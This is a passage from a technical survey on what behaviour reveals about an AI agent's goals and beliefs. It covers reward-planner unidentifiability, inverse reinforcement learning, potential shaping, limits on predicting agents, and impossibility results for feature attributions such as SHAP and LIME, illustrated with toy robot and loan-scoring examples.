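| Ignores the reward and always outputs "east" | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going east, 0 for going west |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going east, 0 for going west |

Each pair only restates the robot's table of actions. In the first row, the robot wants nothing but still goes east. In the second, it wants to do whatever it does. The third row reverses both signs of the second, so the robot wants to avoid what it does and always fails. Reversing the sensible pair in the same way gives a robot that hates the charger and tries to make its return as low as possible.

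The construction works for any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. Watching for longer doesn't help, since their observer already knows what the person would do in every state. New environments don't help either if the planner may be any function at all, because one can define it to output whatever the person does there too. (An explainer that may use any mapping at all between algorithms and neural networks can produce empty matches in a similar way.)

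This matters to anyone who wants to act on the account. Suppose a household robot tries to serve a person's goals but knows only the person's policy. Its regret is the return it loses compared with the best policy for the person's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its regret at least half of the worst possible regret.

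### Whether simplicity picks out the true goal

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. It seems as if it should help here too, because a planner that ignores its reward and has a whole policy written into it looks contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simpler pairs doesn't help, and the first half of their argument is a proof. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity. The proof starts with the simplest pair that fits a person's behaviour. A short instruction applies the pair's planner to its reward, which gives the policy. A few more short instructions turn the policy into any of the empty pairs, for example by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input. If these instructions add at most 20 bits and the simplest pair takes 1,000, each empty pair takes at most 1,020. Reversing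 both signs of a pair also takes only a short instruction, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple too.

In the usual probabilistic version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves the weight of a hypothesis, so a pair that is 20 bits longer starts with about a millionth of the weight. If the true pair happened to be the simplest, it could still have far more weight than the empty ones. To show that the razor goes wrong, Armstrong and Mindermann must also show that the true pair is considerably more complex than the empty ones. They conjecture this and support it with informal arguments.

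One of these arguments is that human irrationality takes a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's planner would need to include the size of every such effect. Another argument is that people disagree about which choices are mistakes, across cultures and within them, so the true pair must contain judgements that the policy doesn't determine. They add that people have looked for a simple way to separate goals from mistakes for thousands of years without finding one.

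Critics reply that this shows only that the true pair is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest way to generate it might run through the true planner and the true reward. The empty pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would have to generate the policy that way and then add a wrapper. A description that carries more information also doesn't have to be longer. "The first million digits of π" is much shorter than a list of those digits, and it also specifies where they come from.

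The critics also compare the problem with physics. One could split the history of the universe into initial conditions that contain every event and laws that do nothing, but few people think this stops simplicity from helping physicists find the real laws. The defenders reply that prediction needs only some combination of laws and conditions that gives the right results, whereas an explainer of goals must get the split itself right. If a brain has no distinct parts that correspond to a planner and a reward, the simplest description of its behaviour may not contain a goal at all.

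The critics are right that the conjecture remains unproven, but their objection gives less reason to think that an explainer could recover the sign of the reward. Engineers often write a controller as a program that minimises a cost, but they could equally have written it to maximise a reward. An explainer that found a table of numbers in the simplest description would still have to determine whether the agent seeks high numbers or low ones, and the descriptions for the two answers would differ in length by a few bits at most.

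Every such comparison also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair is extremely long. They exclude such languages by requiring that the instructions for building the empty pairs be short, but they have no independent test of whether a language is reasonable. Switching between two languages changes lengths by at most a fixed amount. In most scientific uses, that amount matters less as new data rule out the wrong theories. Here all the pairs fit the behaviour perfectly, so new observations of it never reduce the influence of the language.

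Taking running time into account changes little. The planner that takes the highest immediate reward has to check each action against the policy, so in Taxi it runs the policy six times per move. One standard measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so the extra runs add only about 2.6 bits. The planner that ignores its reward runs the policy once, which adds nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three empty pairs. But one could get around this by using one empty pair in some states and another in the rest.

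### Assumptions that restrict the planner

An observer who wants to learn an agent's goals therefore has to assume something about how the agent chooses. This may be easy for an artificial agent, because its developers know how they trained it. An observer who knows that the robot used Q-learning to maximise its return can rule out a planner that ignores the reward. The observer still can't tell the seasoned robot from the ditch-seeking one, and other limits on inferring rewards apply even when the planner is known.

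The agent's program can also help identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win. One program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above half, which suggests she wants the money. Another might estimate it from Bob's confident behaviour and call if it is below half, which suggests she wants to flatter him. A copier would return the right program, but the reader would still have to interpret it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the quantities in the program mean what their names suggest.

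For people, researchers have tried restricting the planner to a family of known biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models agents that may have false beliefs and may give too much weight to immediate rewards. Its method infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together from its moves around a simple grid. When a few moves fit several sets of preferences, as they often do, the method returns a range of explanations similar to those that human judges offered. But it can only find biases in the family its designers chose.

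Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. They simulated twelve agents that moved around 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. Some agents planned optimally, while others looked only a short way ahead, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the twelve also chose their actions with some random noise. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to model how each agent turned rewards into actions, then inferred the rewards. To test each inferred reward, they computed the optimal plan for it and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

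The method had to assume that an agent plans in the same way on every grid. This was not enough, because an agent that maximises a reward behaves the same as one that minimises the negative of that reward. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two further assumptions. In one version, the network started as an imitation of an optimal planner and then adjusted to the agent. In the other, it first learned from 7,000 grids on which the agent's rewards were known. They compared both versions with methods that treated every agent as perfectly rational or as rational apart from random noise.

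| How the method obtained the planner | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumed rationality with noise | 79.7% |
| Learned it, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network introduced errors. For an optimal agent, inference with an exact planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. The exact planner was less robust, and its score fell to 8.7% when an otherwise optimal agent made noisy choices. The agents were simulated and had fairly mild biases, so the assumption that they planned almost optimally was mostly true. With real people, nobody could check that assumption against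 a known reward.

The version with neither kind of help scored 2.6% for each of the twelve agents, which suggests that its inferred rewards contained almost no information about what the agents wanted. It still predicted their behaviour well. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that had started from an optimal planner.

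## What can behaviour alone reveal about goals and beliefs?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any goal fits any behaviour if the observer assumes nothing about how the agent chooses. Suppose instead that the agent is competent, meaning that it takes the actions it expects to serve its goal best. An explainer that sees only what the agent does and what happens next can then rule out many goals and some beliefs, but it usually can't narrow either down to one.

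### Rewards that fit a competent agent

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal, assuming the observer knows the environment's dynamics. Each action the agent passes over gives an inequality, because its value cannot be higher than that of the action taken.

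Take a robot that goes east from the start and east again on the ramp, and suppose that only the socket, the charger and the ditch can carry rewards. Call these rewards x, y and z. Going west from the start is worth x and going east is worth 0.9 × ½(y + z), so the robot's first choice shows that

x ≤ 0.45(y + z)

The robot's choice on the ramp shows only that y + z is not negative. The seasoned robot's rewards (2, 10 and 0) satisfy both conditions, as do the ditch-seeking robot's rewards (2, 0 and 10) and three zeros, which make every policy optimal. But a competent robot with rewards of 5, 10 and 0 would have gone to the socket, so the explainer can rule out those rewards.

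Ng and Russell suggested choosing among the remaining candidates by favouring rewards under which any departure from the observed policy would lose a lot of reward, and by favouring small rewards over large ones. If every reward must lie between −10 and 10, the first preference alone would give −10 to the socket and 10 to both the charger and the ditch. This answer is definite, but nothing in the robot's behaviour suggests that it likes the ditch.

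An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. Suppose a robot chooses partly at random, and its odds of going east rather than west are e raised to the difference between the two action values. At the start, where going east is worth 4.5 and going west is worth 2, the odds are e^(4.5 − 2), or about 12 to 1. An observer who knows this rule and counts many trips can work out that going east is worth 2.5 more than going west. If the robot always took the better action, the observer could tell only that east is at least as good.

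Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave different kinds of evidence unchanged. Two kinds of change have no effect on even the noisy robot's behaviour. One is potential shaping. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same, which is how the seasoned robot's rewards become the ditch-seeking robot's.

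### Rewards that cancel along every path

Ng, Harada and Russell described potential shaping in 1999 as a safe way to give a learning agent extra hints. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. On each move, the agent's reward then changes by the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the ramp has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the rewards change as follows:

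| Move | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to ramp | 0 | +9 | 9 |
| Ramp to start | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Ramp to charger | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Ramp to ditch | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Start to socket | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A trip from the start to the charger has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original rewards and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the new ones. A trip into the ditch has a return of 0 under the original rewards and 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 under the new ones. If the robot climbs the ramp, turns back and goes to the socket, the return is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 under the original rewards and 9 − 9 + 1.62 = 1.62 under the new ones. The returns match because every visit to the ramp adds 9 when the robot enters and subtracts 10 when it leaves one step later, and discounting reduces that 10 to 9.

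Every trip from the start has the same return as before, so the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. But the original rewards suggest that the robot is trying to reach the charger, while the new ones, which give no reward for reaching the charger, suggest that it is trying to reach the ramp.

A claim about the robot's goal is a claim about what training rewarded, and only one of the two reward functions was used to train it. Treating the two as equally correct is reasonable only for someone who just wants to predict what the robot will do on this ramp.

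### What new environments can settle

Watching an agent in several environments removes some of this ambiguity. Suppose someone dries the ramp, so that going east there always leads to the charger. A competent robot with the seasoned robot's rewards would still prefer the ramp, which is now worth 9 from the starting position. A competent robot with the ditch-seeking robot's rewards would get nothing from the ramp and would go to the socket.

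An experimenter can also measure how much the robot values the charger compared with the socket. Suppose the ditch is worth nothing and the experimenter can set the probability p of reaching the charger. The robot goes east when 0.9py is greater than x, so a robot with rewards of 2 for the socket and 10 for the charger switches from the socket to the ramp when p passes 2/9, or about 22%. The experimenter can halve the range in which the switch can lie with each test, so ten tests locate it to within 0.001, which gives the ratio of the two rewards.

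In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proved that an experimenter who can choose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions can recover the agent's reward function as fully as is theoretically possible, with the number of experiments growing only logarithmically. No experiment can reveal the scale of the rewards, because a robot with rewards of 20 and 100 would make the same choices as one with rewards of 2 and 10. In runs that never end, adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

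Amin and Singh attach rewards to states. If rewards may also depend on the move, as they do in the table above, potential shaping remains undetectable under any change to the odds or the layout, because the additions still cancel along every path. Changing where runs end can reveal it. If a run stops as soon as the robot reaches the ramp, the robot never loses the 10 for leaving. A competent robot with the original rewards then goes to the socket to collect 2, while one with the new rewards goes to the ramp to collect 9.

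These experiments work only if the agent carries its goal into a new environment and plans well there. The ramp robots have only a table of action values, so they would keep going east on a dry ramp until further training changed those values. An experimenter could retrain them, but would need their reward functions.

### Beliefs and goals trade off

The problem is harder if the explainer doesn't know what the agent expects, as we have assumed so far. Suppose one robot expects the charger half of the time and gets 10 for it, while another expects it every time and gets 5. Both value going east from the start at 4.5, so nobody could tell them apart by changing the reward for the socket.

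Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, hold the goal fixed by assuming that the agent maximises a utility that observers can measure. They then ask what its behaviour shows about its beliefs. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat beliefs as descriptions that help people predict what an agent will do, whatever goes on inside it. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce.

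Bellot and colleagues define a world model as a set of mechanisms that represents how the agent decides. Each mechanism computes one variable, such as a patient's recovery, from other variables and hidden random factors. The agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model, and a belief is any probability that follows from the model. An agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for everything observers can record there after each possible decision.

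Grounding is a strong assumption. The lucky robot is not grounded in the real ramp, because it has the odds wrong. A grounded agent is not mistaken about the environment in which the explainer watched it, so any ambiguity that remains has another cause.

### Two models of the same patients

In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, d = 0 and d = 1. The utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. The outcome depends on blood pressure, which is also 0 or 1, and on a hidden factor that divides patients into five equally common types. The system has tried both treatments often enough for observers to know how frequently each combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs.

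Suppose doctors now want to use the system on patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. Bellot and colleagues give two models that the system might have. The table shows each patient's outcome under d = 0, followed by the outcome under d = 1:

| Hidden type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcomes, both models | Pressure fixed at 1, first model | Pressure fixed at 1, second model |
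|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit all the observations. They also agree about types 1 and 4 on the new drug, because those patients had a blood pressure of 1 anyway. They disagree about the other three types, whom nobody has seen with a blood pressure of 1. For patients on the new drug, a system with the first model would choose d = 1, since it expects 80% of them to do well with d = 1 and only 20% with d = 0. A system with the second model would choose d = 0, since it expects 80% to do well with d = 0 and only 40% with d = 1. By the two-agents argument, no explainer that sees only the two systems' past behaviour can be right about both.

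The behaviour still limits how strongly the system can prefer either treatment. The 40% of patients with a blood pressure of 1 all do well on d = 1, and half of them do well on d = 0. The system could believe anything about the other 60%. In the worst case for d = 1, it believes they would all do well on d = 0 and none on d = 1. The expected utility of d = 1 minus that of d = 0, which Bellot and colleagues call the preference gap, would then be 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for d = 0, it believes they would all do well on d = 1 and none on d = 0, and the gap would be (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8.

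If either of these worst cases were above zero, the explainer could rule out the other treatment. Neither is, so both treatments remain possible. Without any observations, each gap could be as low as −1, so watching the system has narrowed the possibilities, but not enough for the explainer to predict its choice.

### When behaviour rules out a decision

An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if there is at least one decision that every model fitting its behaviour rules out. It is strongly predictable if this is true of every decision except one. When there are only two possible decisions, the two properties are the same.

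Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues gives an exact condition for weak predictability when a variable is set to a new value. The explainer compares the worst case for one decision with the best case for another. Cases where the variable already had the new value keep their observed outcomes. All other cases count as failures for the first decision and successes for the second. If the first decision still does better, the agent will not take the second. If no pair of decisions passes this test, then in every pair, each decision is better under some of the models that fit the agent's behaviour.

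When the decision doesn't affect the variable and the agent has no other information about the case, the test can be passed only if the new value occurred in more than half of the observed cases. A blood pressure of 1 occurred in only 40%, so no pattern of outcomes could have made the medical system predictable. Suppose 90% of patients had a blood pressure of 1, and their successes made up 70% of all cases under d = 1 and 30% under d = 0. The worst case for d = 1 would be 0.7 and the best case for d = 0 would be 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the explainer could be certain that the system would not choose d = 0.

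More knowledge about causes makes prediction easier. If no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, patients on the new drug will respond like those who already had a blood pressure of 1. All of them would do well on d = 1 and half would on d = 0, so an agent that knew this would choose d = 1. Bellot and colleagues show that the limits also tighten even if the absence of hidden factors is assumed only among patients who share the same value of some other recorded variable. They tighten too if the agent is grounded in several environments, for example because it trained on experiments that fixed some of the variables.

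Weaker assumptions about the agent have the opposite effect:

| What the explainer assumes | Lowest gap in favour of d = 1 | Lowest gap in favour of d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is grounded and maximises the measured utility | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It maximises its own measure of health, which is positive in at least 90% of measured successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
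| It knows only that something about blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |

Bellot and colleagues estimated the second row by random sampling, which can miss the extremes; the exact values are −0.6 and −0.9. The last row follows from a theorem about changes whose nature the agent doesn't know, and it holds whatever the agent did before. Some information about the change can help. If the agent learns that 90% of patients in a new, older population have a blood pressure of 1, the lowest gap in favour of d = 1 rises to at least −0.55, but the other limit stays at −1.

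Behaviour can leave some of a system's beliefs undetermined even in the environment where it trained. Suppose observers measure blood pressure before treatment and want to know how many patients the system believes it harms by giving d = 1, meaning patients who do badly on d = 1 but would have done well on d = 0. Nobody with a blood pressure of 1 is harmed, because they all do well on d = 1. Among the other patients, those who do well on d = 0 make up 20% of all patients, and so do those who do well on d = 1. These could be the same people or entirely different people, so the system could believe it harms anywhere from 0 to 20% of all patients.

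Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to a person if its expected utility would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. They prove that the range of beliefs about this difference in expected utility that are compatible with an agent's behaviour always has a width of 1 and includes zero. Behaviour can therefore never show that an agent believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair.

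### Reading an agent's odds from its bets

An agent that can pursue many goals reveals far more about what it expects. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that take a goal and everything that has happened so far as input, and return an action. A goal may be a state to reach, a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. The agent is competent, meaning that for every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

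Richens and colleagues offer the agent a choice between two bets, using goals constructed so that its action shows which bet it is pursuing. Suppose the ramp robot accepts goals and returns to the start after every trip. The explainer asks it to try for the charger 100 times and to pursue one of two outcomes, either at most r successes or more than r. A robot that knows the odds are even will bet on "more than r" when r is 49 or lower and on "at most r" when r is 50 or higher. From the point where it switches, the explainer can infer that the odds are about one half.

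This reverses the experiment with the socket and the charger, where the experimenter knew the odds and varied them to find the ratio of two rewards. The explainer now knows the goal and varies it to find the odds. Richens and colleagues group the two methods with planning, which produces a policy from a goal and a model of the environment. Each of the three methods uses two of the goal, the model and the policy to work out the third.

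If an action leads to a certain state with probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This gives 0.1 for even odds and an agent that is at least half as successful as the best possible one on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. An agent only a tenth as successful as the best would give the same accuracy on goals with up to 501 sub-goals. So the agent can be poor at long tasks, as long as it doesn't fail at them entirely. The method needs only the agent's choices, whereas Letcher and colleagues needed its action values.

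Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the formula would suggest. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one small environment.

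The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, that the agent can reach any state from any other, that it observes the state fully and that it doesn't choose its actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a similar result with the last two assumptions relaxed. The agent must also accept goals, and a robot built for a single task may have no way to receive another.

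Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the immediate result of its action without its policy narrowing down the probability of any result. To choose well, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to give the desired result, not how likely that is.

The formula is also too imprecise for rare events. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of causing a fire, the formula allows an error of about 0.0045 for an optimal agent with up to 101 sub-goals. That is more than four times the probability of the fire, so the agent may have learned nothing about it. This seriously limits the formula's use for checking whether an agent takes rare accidents into account.

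The theorem also recovers the true odds, rather than the agent's own estimate of them, because competence means succeeding in the real environment. The lucky robot would not count as competent. It expects to reach the charger on every attempt, so it would bet on "more than 99" out of 100 and almost certainly lose.

But the lucky robot's bets would still reveal what it expects. Richens and colleagues show that if success is judged by the agent's own model rather than by what really happens, the same method recovers that model, within the same error. This is the best result so far for inferring an agent's expectations from behaviour alone. The seasoned and lucky robots were indistinguishable because each had only one goal, and we could tell them apart at once if they could take bets. However, we must already know that the agent has a model, acts consistently with it and pursues the goals it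 receives. If an agent planned badly, its bets could fail to reveal some of what it knew.

### Intentions from observed runs

Many agents don't accept new goals, and an outside observer may have only recordings of what they did. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this case. It starts with a policy graph, a simplified map of the agent's behaviour. A person chooses a short list of facts that describe each situation, such as what the agent is holding. A program then uses the recordings to count how often the agent took each action in each situation and what came next.

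The person also proposes desires that the agent might have, each consisting of a set of situations and an action to perform in them. In Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make onion soup, the desire to serve soup is a desire to use the "interact" action while holding soup and facing the serving counter. The agent's intention to fulfil a desire is the probability, according to the graph, that it will fulfil it from its present situation.

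In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) tested the method on pairs of agents, using 1,500 recorded games of up to 400 steps. In one situation, an agent stood in front of a pot of finished soup, holding an empty dish. Its intention to serve the soup was 0.505, meaning that it went on to do so in 50.5% of cases. In the other 49.5%, it left the serving to its partner, which imitated human players and could get stuck holding a dish of its own.

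The method attributes an intention to an agent only when the intention's probability reaches a commitment threshold that the user sets. At a threshold of 0.5, it attributes an intention to serve soup to the agent at the pot, but at 0.51 it attributes none.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues score the resulting explanations in two ways. Interpretability is the share of time during which the method attributes some intention to the agent. Reliability is the average probability that the agent fulfils an intention once the method has attributed it. Suppose an agent spends 10% of its time in situations where it has a 90% chance of serving soup, 30% in situations where it has a 60% chance, and the rest where it has almost none. With a threshold of 0.5, interpretability is 40% and reliability is (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.4 = 67.5%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases reliability to 90% but reduces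 interpretability to 10%.

Reliability in this sense is an average of probabilities that all reach the threshold, so it can never fall below the threshold. It measures how often a forecast comes true according to the graph, so an agent that tries hard at something difficult will score badly. The interpretability score also depends on circumstances. In one kitchen layout, an agent was attributed no intention for much of the game because it spent 80% of the time waiting for its partner to pass it onions.

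Any mistakes in the graph also carry over to the scores. One way to check the graph is to use it to choose actions in place of the agent and compare the rewards. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that the graph sometimes earns more than the original agent, which suggests that it represents a different policy. The graph also can't explain why an agent rarely or never took an action in the recordings, because they contain too little evidence about what would have followed.

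### How much an as-if account claims

An account based on a policy graph is more limited than an account of what the agent expects, because it only forecasts behaviour. Further observation can confirm or refute a forecast such as "From here, it goes on to serve soup about half of the time". On the ramp, the graph would correctly give both the seasoned robot and the lucky robot a 50% chance of reaching the charger.

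It would also give both robots a 50% chance of ending up in the ditch. If someone proposed reaching the ditch as a desire, the method would attribute an intention to reach it as strong as the intention to reach the charger. The person who proposes the desires therefore judges which result the robot is aiming for. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that attributing intentions may not be strictly right, but defend it as useful for making sense of behaviour.

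An account that fits a whole set of beliefs to an agent's behaviour can also be a very weak claim about the agent. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if it were maximising some utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that beliefs and a utility may fit even an agent that acts purely at random and has learned nothing about its environment.

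An explainer can correctly say that the lucky robot behaves as if it expected the charger half of the time, if this means only that such an expectation would produce the same behaviour. In that sense, the explainer can also correctly say that the robot behaves as if it expected the charger every time, and can say either of the seasoned robot. The user therefore can't learn from these statements what either robot expects.

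Using an as-if account to predict behaviour in a new situation makes it a stronger claim, which can be wrong for the same reason as an ordinary claim about what a robot expects. Suppose the reward for the socket rises from 2 to 6, and both robots make enough trips there to learn this but no more trips over the ramp. The seasoned robot now compares 6 with 4.5 and goes west. The lucky robot compares 6 with 9 and still goes east. Someone who had described the lucky robot as if it expected the charger half of the time would have wrongly predicted that it would go west.

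Even an as-if account that predicted every action of the two learners with identical tables would not show which state each of them expected.

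## How much do explanations of single decisions tell about a complex model?

People who ask for an explanation often want to know about one decision, such as why a bank refused them a loan. The usual methods describe how a model, meaning any function that turns inputs into an output, handles one input. An agent's policy is such a function too, because it turns the features of a state into an action or a score for each action. But most of the theory concerns one-shot predictors, whose outputs don't affect their later inputs, and a loan model is the easiest place to start.

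### Two explanations of one score

Suppose a bank's model scores each applicant by the formula

score = 6d − d² + dy

where d is her debt in thousands of pounds and y is the number of years she has held her job. A little debt raises the score and a lot of debt lowers it. One applicant owes £5,000 and has held her job for a year, so she scores 30 − 25 + 5 = 10. Someone with no debt and a new job would score 0.

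A feature attribution divides an output among the inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, compares the applicant with a baseline, which here is the person with no debt and a new job. It changes the inputs one at a time from the baseline's values to the applicant's, notes how much each change adds to the score, and averages the results over every possible order:

| Order of changes | Added by debt | Added by years in job |
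|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 5 | 5 |
| Years in job first | 10 | 0 |
| SHAP value (average) | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Integrated gradients, another common method, moves all the inputs together from the baseline to the applicant's values and adds up the effect of each input along the way. The slope of the score with respect to debt, 6 − 2d + y, averages 1.5 along this route. Debt rises by 5, so it again gets 1.5 × 5 = 7.5. Years in the job again get 2.5.

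Both calculations are correct, but the applicant would be wrong to take +7.5 to mean that more debt would help her. Borrowing another £1,000 would lower her score from 10 to 6, and repaying £1,000 would raise it to 12.

A SHAP value of zero can mislead in the same way. An applicant with the same job and a debt of £6,500 would get a value of exactly 0 for debt, yet repaying £1,000 would raise her score from 3.25 to 8.25.

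LIME, a third method, fits a simple surrogate model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the model's outputs near the case being explained. For the first applicant, varying debt by £1,000 and job history by a year in either direction gives weights of −3 for each extra £1,000 of debt and +5 for each extra year. LIME and SHAP give debt opposite signs because SHAP divides up the difference in output between her case and a distant baseline, while LIME describes how the output changes near her case.

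Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that these three methods and five others can all be seen as fitting a linear function to the model. They differ only in the region where they fit it and in how they measure the error. (In the version of LIME that Han and colleagues analyse, the method keeps or blanks out whole inputs, which brings it closer to SHAP.)

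They also prove that no such fit is good everywhere unless the model is as simple as the surrogate. With one year in the job, the loan score is 7d − d², which is 0 at no debt, 12.25 at £3,500 and 0 again at £7,000. A straight line that comes within 6 points of the score at both ends can't be above 6 in the middle, so every line is wrong by more than 6 points somewhere. The line LIME found near £5,000 predicts the effect of small repayments well, but it gives a score of 25 for someone with no debt.

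Nobody can therefore pick the best explanation without first saying which changes to the input matter. Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method that would recover the model exactly if the model were linear. That is a sensible minimum, but meeting it is little evidence that the method will explain a highly nonlinear model correctly.

### Why an attribution can be no better than a guess

An applicant can't check an attribution against the formula, because she doesn't have the formula. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what she can conclude from the attribution alone. They consider methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

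φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions, one per input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose the score depends only on debt and the baseline is no debt. Completeness then fixes the attribution as the applicant's score minus the score for no debt. Here are three models that the bank might be using:

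| Debt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| £3,000 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| £4,000 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| £5,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| £6,000 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Attribution for a debt of £5,000 | +10 | +10 | −10 |

Models A and B give this applicant the same score and the same attribution, but more debt would help her under A and harm her under B. Models B and C give the same score as each other at every debt of £3,000 or more, yet their attributions have opposite signs.

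The general proof works in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behaviour near the applicant, then bend the function further away, where some baseline cases lie, until the attribution reaches any number they like. Linearity extends this to models with many inputs, because the proof can use a function that ignores all inputs but one. The proof needs some baseline cases outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models rich enough to include the bent functions. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear models aren't, and all the common methods give the right answer for them.

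Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. The user wants to decide between two claims, for example that more debt raises the score (the null hypothesis) and that it lowers it (the alternative). She uses some rule that turns the attribution into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. The rule's specificity is its chance of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is its chance of rejecting it when the alternative is true, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem says that

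specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Models A and B show why. The rule receives +10 from both, so by the two-agents argument its chances of being right about A and about B add up to exactly 1. A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin does just as well. Any short summary will give some pair of models the same account, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues adds that there is always such a pair that differs on exactly the question the user is asking.

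### Does it happen with ordinary models?

A worst-case limit doesn't show how well attributions do on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues first consider the functions axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from the standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1, a complete and linear method gives the wrong sign for 25% to 50% of these functions, as long as the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1.

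That condition isn't quite enough. When n = 2 and the baseline is −0.8 half of the time and 0.8 the other half, the sign is wrong for about 31% of functions. If the baseline is instead always 0.8, the condition still holds, but the sign is wrong for only about 2%. The claim is true if the baseline values average zero, which is common because researchers often centre their data. The comparison also shows that a nearby baseline is a far better guide to small changes than a distant one.

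The experiments are more persuasive. Bilodeau and colleagues used five standard tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and computed attributions for 20 test cases per network. To measure an input's true effect, they moved it up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then tested whether the attribution could show which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

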